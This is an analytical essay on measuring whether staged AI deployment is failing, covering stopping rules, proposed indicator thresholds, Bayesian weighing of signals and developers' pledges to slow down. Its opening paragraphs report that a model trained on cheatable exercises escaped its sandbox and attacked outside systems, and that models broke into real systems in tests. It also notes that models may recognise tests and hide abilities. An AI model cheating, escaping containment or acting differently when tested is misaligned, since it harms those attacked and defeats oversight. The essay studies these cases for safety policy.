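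Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It had not behaved as badly before the extra training. Because the researchers changed one thing and compared the results, the experiment is better evidence of cause than any account of a single accident, though Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training explains everything.

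Explanations written soon after an event deserve some caution. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September, after rerunning the models with altered evidence, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the behavior misaligned, so an outsider who had classified the incidents as a "configuration error" in July would have drawn the wrong lesson. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

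Case histories are a poor guide to how often staged deployment works. People write them about failures, and sometimes about recoveries a company is proud of, but seldom about releases where nothing went wrong. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o. If the one it later withdrew was among them, the failure rate was one in five, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 70%. Adding famous cases from other companies would bias the estimate upward, because they are famous for having gone wrong.

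Anthropic's review is unusual because it reports how many test runs were searched. The first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and a later search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. These figures measure how often models broke into real systems under one company's test conditions. METR wants companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst or at least review the findings, which would make these rates comparable between companies. Researchers would also need a log of releases, including the uneventful ones, to learn how often staging prevents harm. It would record the stages each release went through and the faults each stage caught or missed.

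## Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Even a complete log of releases would not settle the argument if each side could read it before deciding what counts as failure. The American ruling on cloned voices in robocalls took 18 days or almost five years, depending on which event you count from. Supporters of staged deployment who already know both figures will probably choose the 18 days, while critics will probably choose the five years.

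Medical researchers and psychologists guard against this with preregistration. Before they collect any data, they publish their hypothesis, what they will measure and how they will analyze it. Without that commitment, a researcher with eight unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, has a 34% chance of finding at least one false effect to report.

Drug trials have a further problem, because doctors check the results while patients are still taking the drug, and each check adds a chance of a false finding. If they test a useless drug once, at the usual standard of significance, they will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%. Trial designers therefore write a stopping rule, which sets when anyone may look at the results and how large a difference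 must be to end the trial. One common rule ends a trial early only for a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

In large trials, an independent committee usually reviews these early results and recommends to the manufacturer whether to continue. With AI, the company that sells the model usually holds the data and makes the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. If a threshold were set in advance, these evaluators could also report when it had been crossed.

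### Eight indicators

The thresholds below are proposals, and reasonable people could set them elsewhere. Each row belongs to one of the five conditions.

| Indicator | Data source | Who holds the data | Updates | Proposed threshold | Likeliest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps: a newly public model's lead over the trend in hacking | Benchmarks and expert-timed tasks | AISI, Epoch AI | Each main release | More than 4 months | Too few models to fix the trend |
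| Small steps: danger level found only in tests after release | The original tests, with more computing and better software | Developers, AISI | Twice a year | 2 of the last 6 models | Newer software contains answers to the test |
| Visible harm: median time from the start of misuse to its discovery | Case files | Developers | Quarterly | Over half the time between main releases | A search of old records found long-running cases |
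| Someone responds: known harms with no official response after two years | Dated laws, rulings and guidance | Public, but scattered | Twice a year | Over half | Many minor harms joined the list |
| Timely response: flaws patched within 90 days of a report | Disclosure records | Software makers, Anthropic | Monthly | Lower than a year earlier, two quarters running | A flood of false or trivial reports |
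| Timely response: skill at spotting AI fakes | Tests with old and new models' pictures | Nobody yet | Yearly | Better models outweigh human learning, two years running | The later sample had less practice |
| Lessons carry over: severe incidents per billion uses | Monitoring logs | Developers | Each main release | Rates rise across four releases, with a growing share of repeats | Better detection |
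| Lessons carry over: a new model repeats a documented failure | Simulations of the failure | Developers | Each main release | More than half as often as its predecessor | The model knew it was in a simulation |

Plans based on the trend come too late if a model jumps ahead of it by more than the time open-weight models take to catch up, which AISI put at four months for hacking. This threshold applies to the central estimate of the jump because the uncertainty is so wide. A rule that required certainty would have missed Mythos Preview, which could have been as little as three months ahead of the trend.

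Tests before release can also underestimate how large a step is. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Repeating the tests later with better methods would catch some of these errors. One missed danger level might be an error in one test. But OpenAI made six main releases in under nine months, so missing the danger level in two of them would mean it was misjudging its own models about every four months.

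The limit on discovery time depends on the pace of releases. If discovery takes more than half the interval between releases, most of what developers could learn from one release comes too late for the next. At OpenAI's recent pace, the limit would be about three and a half weeks.

Two years is generous for official responses. It allows time for about 15 main releases at the same pace, and if most known harms still have no response after that many, the releases are not prompting institutions to act. The patching threshold compares software makers with their own past because even the large firms in Glasswing were slow before they had the model, so a fixed target would be misleading. Two quarters are enough to rule out a single bad month, like October 2026, as the explanation.

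Results on spotting fakes should cover two years, because one year's result could reflect a single unusually good image generator and waiting for a third would take too long. Four incident rates would rise in order by luck 1 time in 24, which is close to the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If each new model repeats a documented failure half as often as the last, the failure falls to about 6% of its original frequency after four releases. Anthropic's newer models would pass this halving test, since they repeated Mythos 5's failure less than half as often.

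Anyone who sets thresholds now has already seen the figures for 2026 and may unintentionally choose numbers that confirm what they believed. The scheme is therefore a fair test only of releases made after its publication. It has no threshold for employment because researchers still disagree about which jobs AI has removed, so they would also disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

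A developer that names the possible innocent explanations for a bad result in advance has less room to make excuses later. For example, it might attribute a rise in severe incidents to better detectors. It can test this by running the old detectors on the new records. If the rise still appears, better detectors don't explain it. Without such a check, the rise should still be treated as a warning.

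Missing figures need a rule too, since developers hold much of the data. If an unpublished figure counted as a pass, a company could avoid every alarm by publishing nothing. It would be better to list the figure as missing, and to count it as an alarm if the company has stopped publishing it. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, which could eventually supply some of these figures.

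### Combining the signals

No single indicator is strong enough to settle the question, so the results have to be combined. The weight of a signal is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if the method is failing divided by the probability of seeing it if the method is working. With three independent signals,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃

Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that staged deployment is failing, which is odds of 1 to 4. A signal that is twice as likely if the method is failing as if it is working doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. A second such signal raises them to 4 to 4, or 50%, and a third to 8 to 4, or 67%. If each signal were only 1.5 times as likely under failure, three signals would raise the probability to 46%. These ratios are judgments, so people should write them down beforehand too.

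That calculation leaves out the indicators that did not cross their thresholds. Suppose each of the eight independently has a 40% chance of crossing within a year if the method is failing, and a 20% chance if it is working. Each crossing then doubles the odds of failure, and each indicator that does not cross multiplies them by 60/80, or 0.75. If three cross and five do not, the probability of failure is 32%, less than half the figure obtained by counting only the three crossings. Four crossings bring it to 56%, and five to 77%. A single crossing is weak evidence of failure, because even if the method works, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight indicators will cross within the year.

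Signals are independent here if, once we know whether the method is failing, one signal crossing its threshold does not make another more likely to cross its own. Real indicators often share a cause. If three of them carry the same information, together they double the odds only once, and the probability that the method is failing is 33% instead of 67%.

Even a small overlap between the signals greatly weakens the evidence they provide together. Suppose the three signals are independent in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a single event, such as a scandal that sends every investigator searching, makes either all of them cross or none of them cross. If the method is working, all three will cross in about 2.7% of years, and the single event will account for nearly three quarters of those cases. All three crossing is then only about 3.6 times as likely if the method is failing as if it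 is working, rather than eight times, and the probability that the method is failing when all three cross is 47%.

In October 2026, for example, Japan's regulator received far more breach reports, British officials saw more AI-assisted attacks, and Microsoft fixed a record number of flaws. Doubling the odds once for each of these would overcount the evidence, because the newly published flaws may have contributed to the breaches, and capable open-weight models may have contributed to all three trends. Anyone using the table should first group the indicators that depend on the same event or the same company's monitoring, then count each group as little more than one signal.

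### How sure is sure enough

A probability of 47% or 67% does not by itself determine whether to slow down. That also depends on the cost of being wrong. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real failure, slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above

*F*/(*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If missing a failure is four times as bad, the limit is 20%, so the person in the example should slow down before any alarm goes off. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5%.

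False alarms are harmful. A delay keeps a useful model from patients and programmers, and from defenders who could have used it to find security flaws. It may give the lead to a less careful competitor. Repeated needless delays may also lead people to ignore later alarms. But when developers miss a failure, they can repeat the mistake in every later release, and some harms can't be undone. A developer could therefore reasonably wait for strong evidence before delaying a model over spam, but not before delaying one that might help someone engineer a virus.

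A developer can also match its response to the evidence. If the estimate is 20%, it might pay for an outside audit; at 40%, it might keep the next model in early access for longer; and at 60%, it might withhold that model. The developer then doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything based on a rough estimate.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could still release the models, so a false alarm would do relatively little harm.

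Larger measures are harder to adopt in time. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly sought policies that kept options open, such as transparency laws and data collection, because little more had seemed possible. By then, he thought, the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", with Mythos Preview perhaps the clearest example. But by then Mythos Preview already existed, and defenders had only months to prepare before others caught up. If governments and companies agree in advance on a measure and the threshold that would trigger it, they can at least do the arguing before time is short.

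### What developers have said would slow them

OpenAI set out its most general condition in the 30 November 2026 statement calling for limits on superintelligence. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that before AI passes each in a series of capability thresholds, someone should have to demonstrate that "sufficient safeguards" are in place. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as a good stopping rule for a dangerous technology should. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

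On the same day, Anthropic announced a more concrete step, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use.

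Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six further generations of models, over which the waits would total only twelve weeks.

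*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a forecasting model. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These forecasts are very uncertain. Amodei could be right that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race between companies a few months apart, even if the delay gives the rest of society hardly any more time.

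The 14-day wait is also a speed limit rather than a stopping rule, because it applies whatever anyone observes. It does not delay public release. OpenAI has something closer to a trial's stopping rule for its own systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and to trigger an automatic pause if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI set the condition and the response in advance, but the condition concerns what a model does inside the company.

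*Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Altman's October interview with Politico, in which he accepted that harm will happen "as society figures out the resilience". He would not give up AI's benefits to guarantee no scams or major hacks, but he would not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control.

He is right that a single scam is a poor reason to withdraw a useful product. But there is a wide range of harm between scams and catastrophe, and he didn't say what level of harm within it would lead OpenAI to release models differently, or how anyone would know that society was failing to develop the resilience. He predicted "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. If that means at least a hundred times as much, harm worth more than 1% of the benefits would prove him wrong, but nobody measures either total.

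None of these statements specifies a measurable observation about society that would change a company's release policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the closest, a June proposal for a way to slow or pause development if AI begins improving itself faster than society can manage the consequences. That condition mentions society, but Anthropic's trigger is self-improvement, and the article gives no measure of what society can manage. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman has said limits on superintelligence can rise as "human capabilities grow". Altman did not say whether the limits should be lowered if people became less capable, for example by relying too much on AI.

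Amodei's reasons for slowing down were also about models. In September he cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what would persuade the company of this. OpenAI came closer to specifying this in 2019 with its remark about misuse of GPT-2, but it set no threshold.

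Developers have an understandable reason to avoid such commitments. They can test and change their models, but they can't make a legislature act or a hospital install its updates. If a company promised to wait until society was ready, a slow government could hold up its products indefinitely while competitors released theirs.

A company can make a release depend on conditions in society without giving anyone a veto. For example, it could promise to keep its next model in early access for an extra month if, for two quarters in a row, software makers patched a smaller share of reported flaws within 90 days than they had a year earlier. The delay would be short, and the company could make the promise without a new law or its competitors' agreement.
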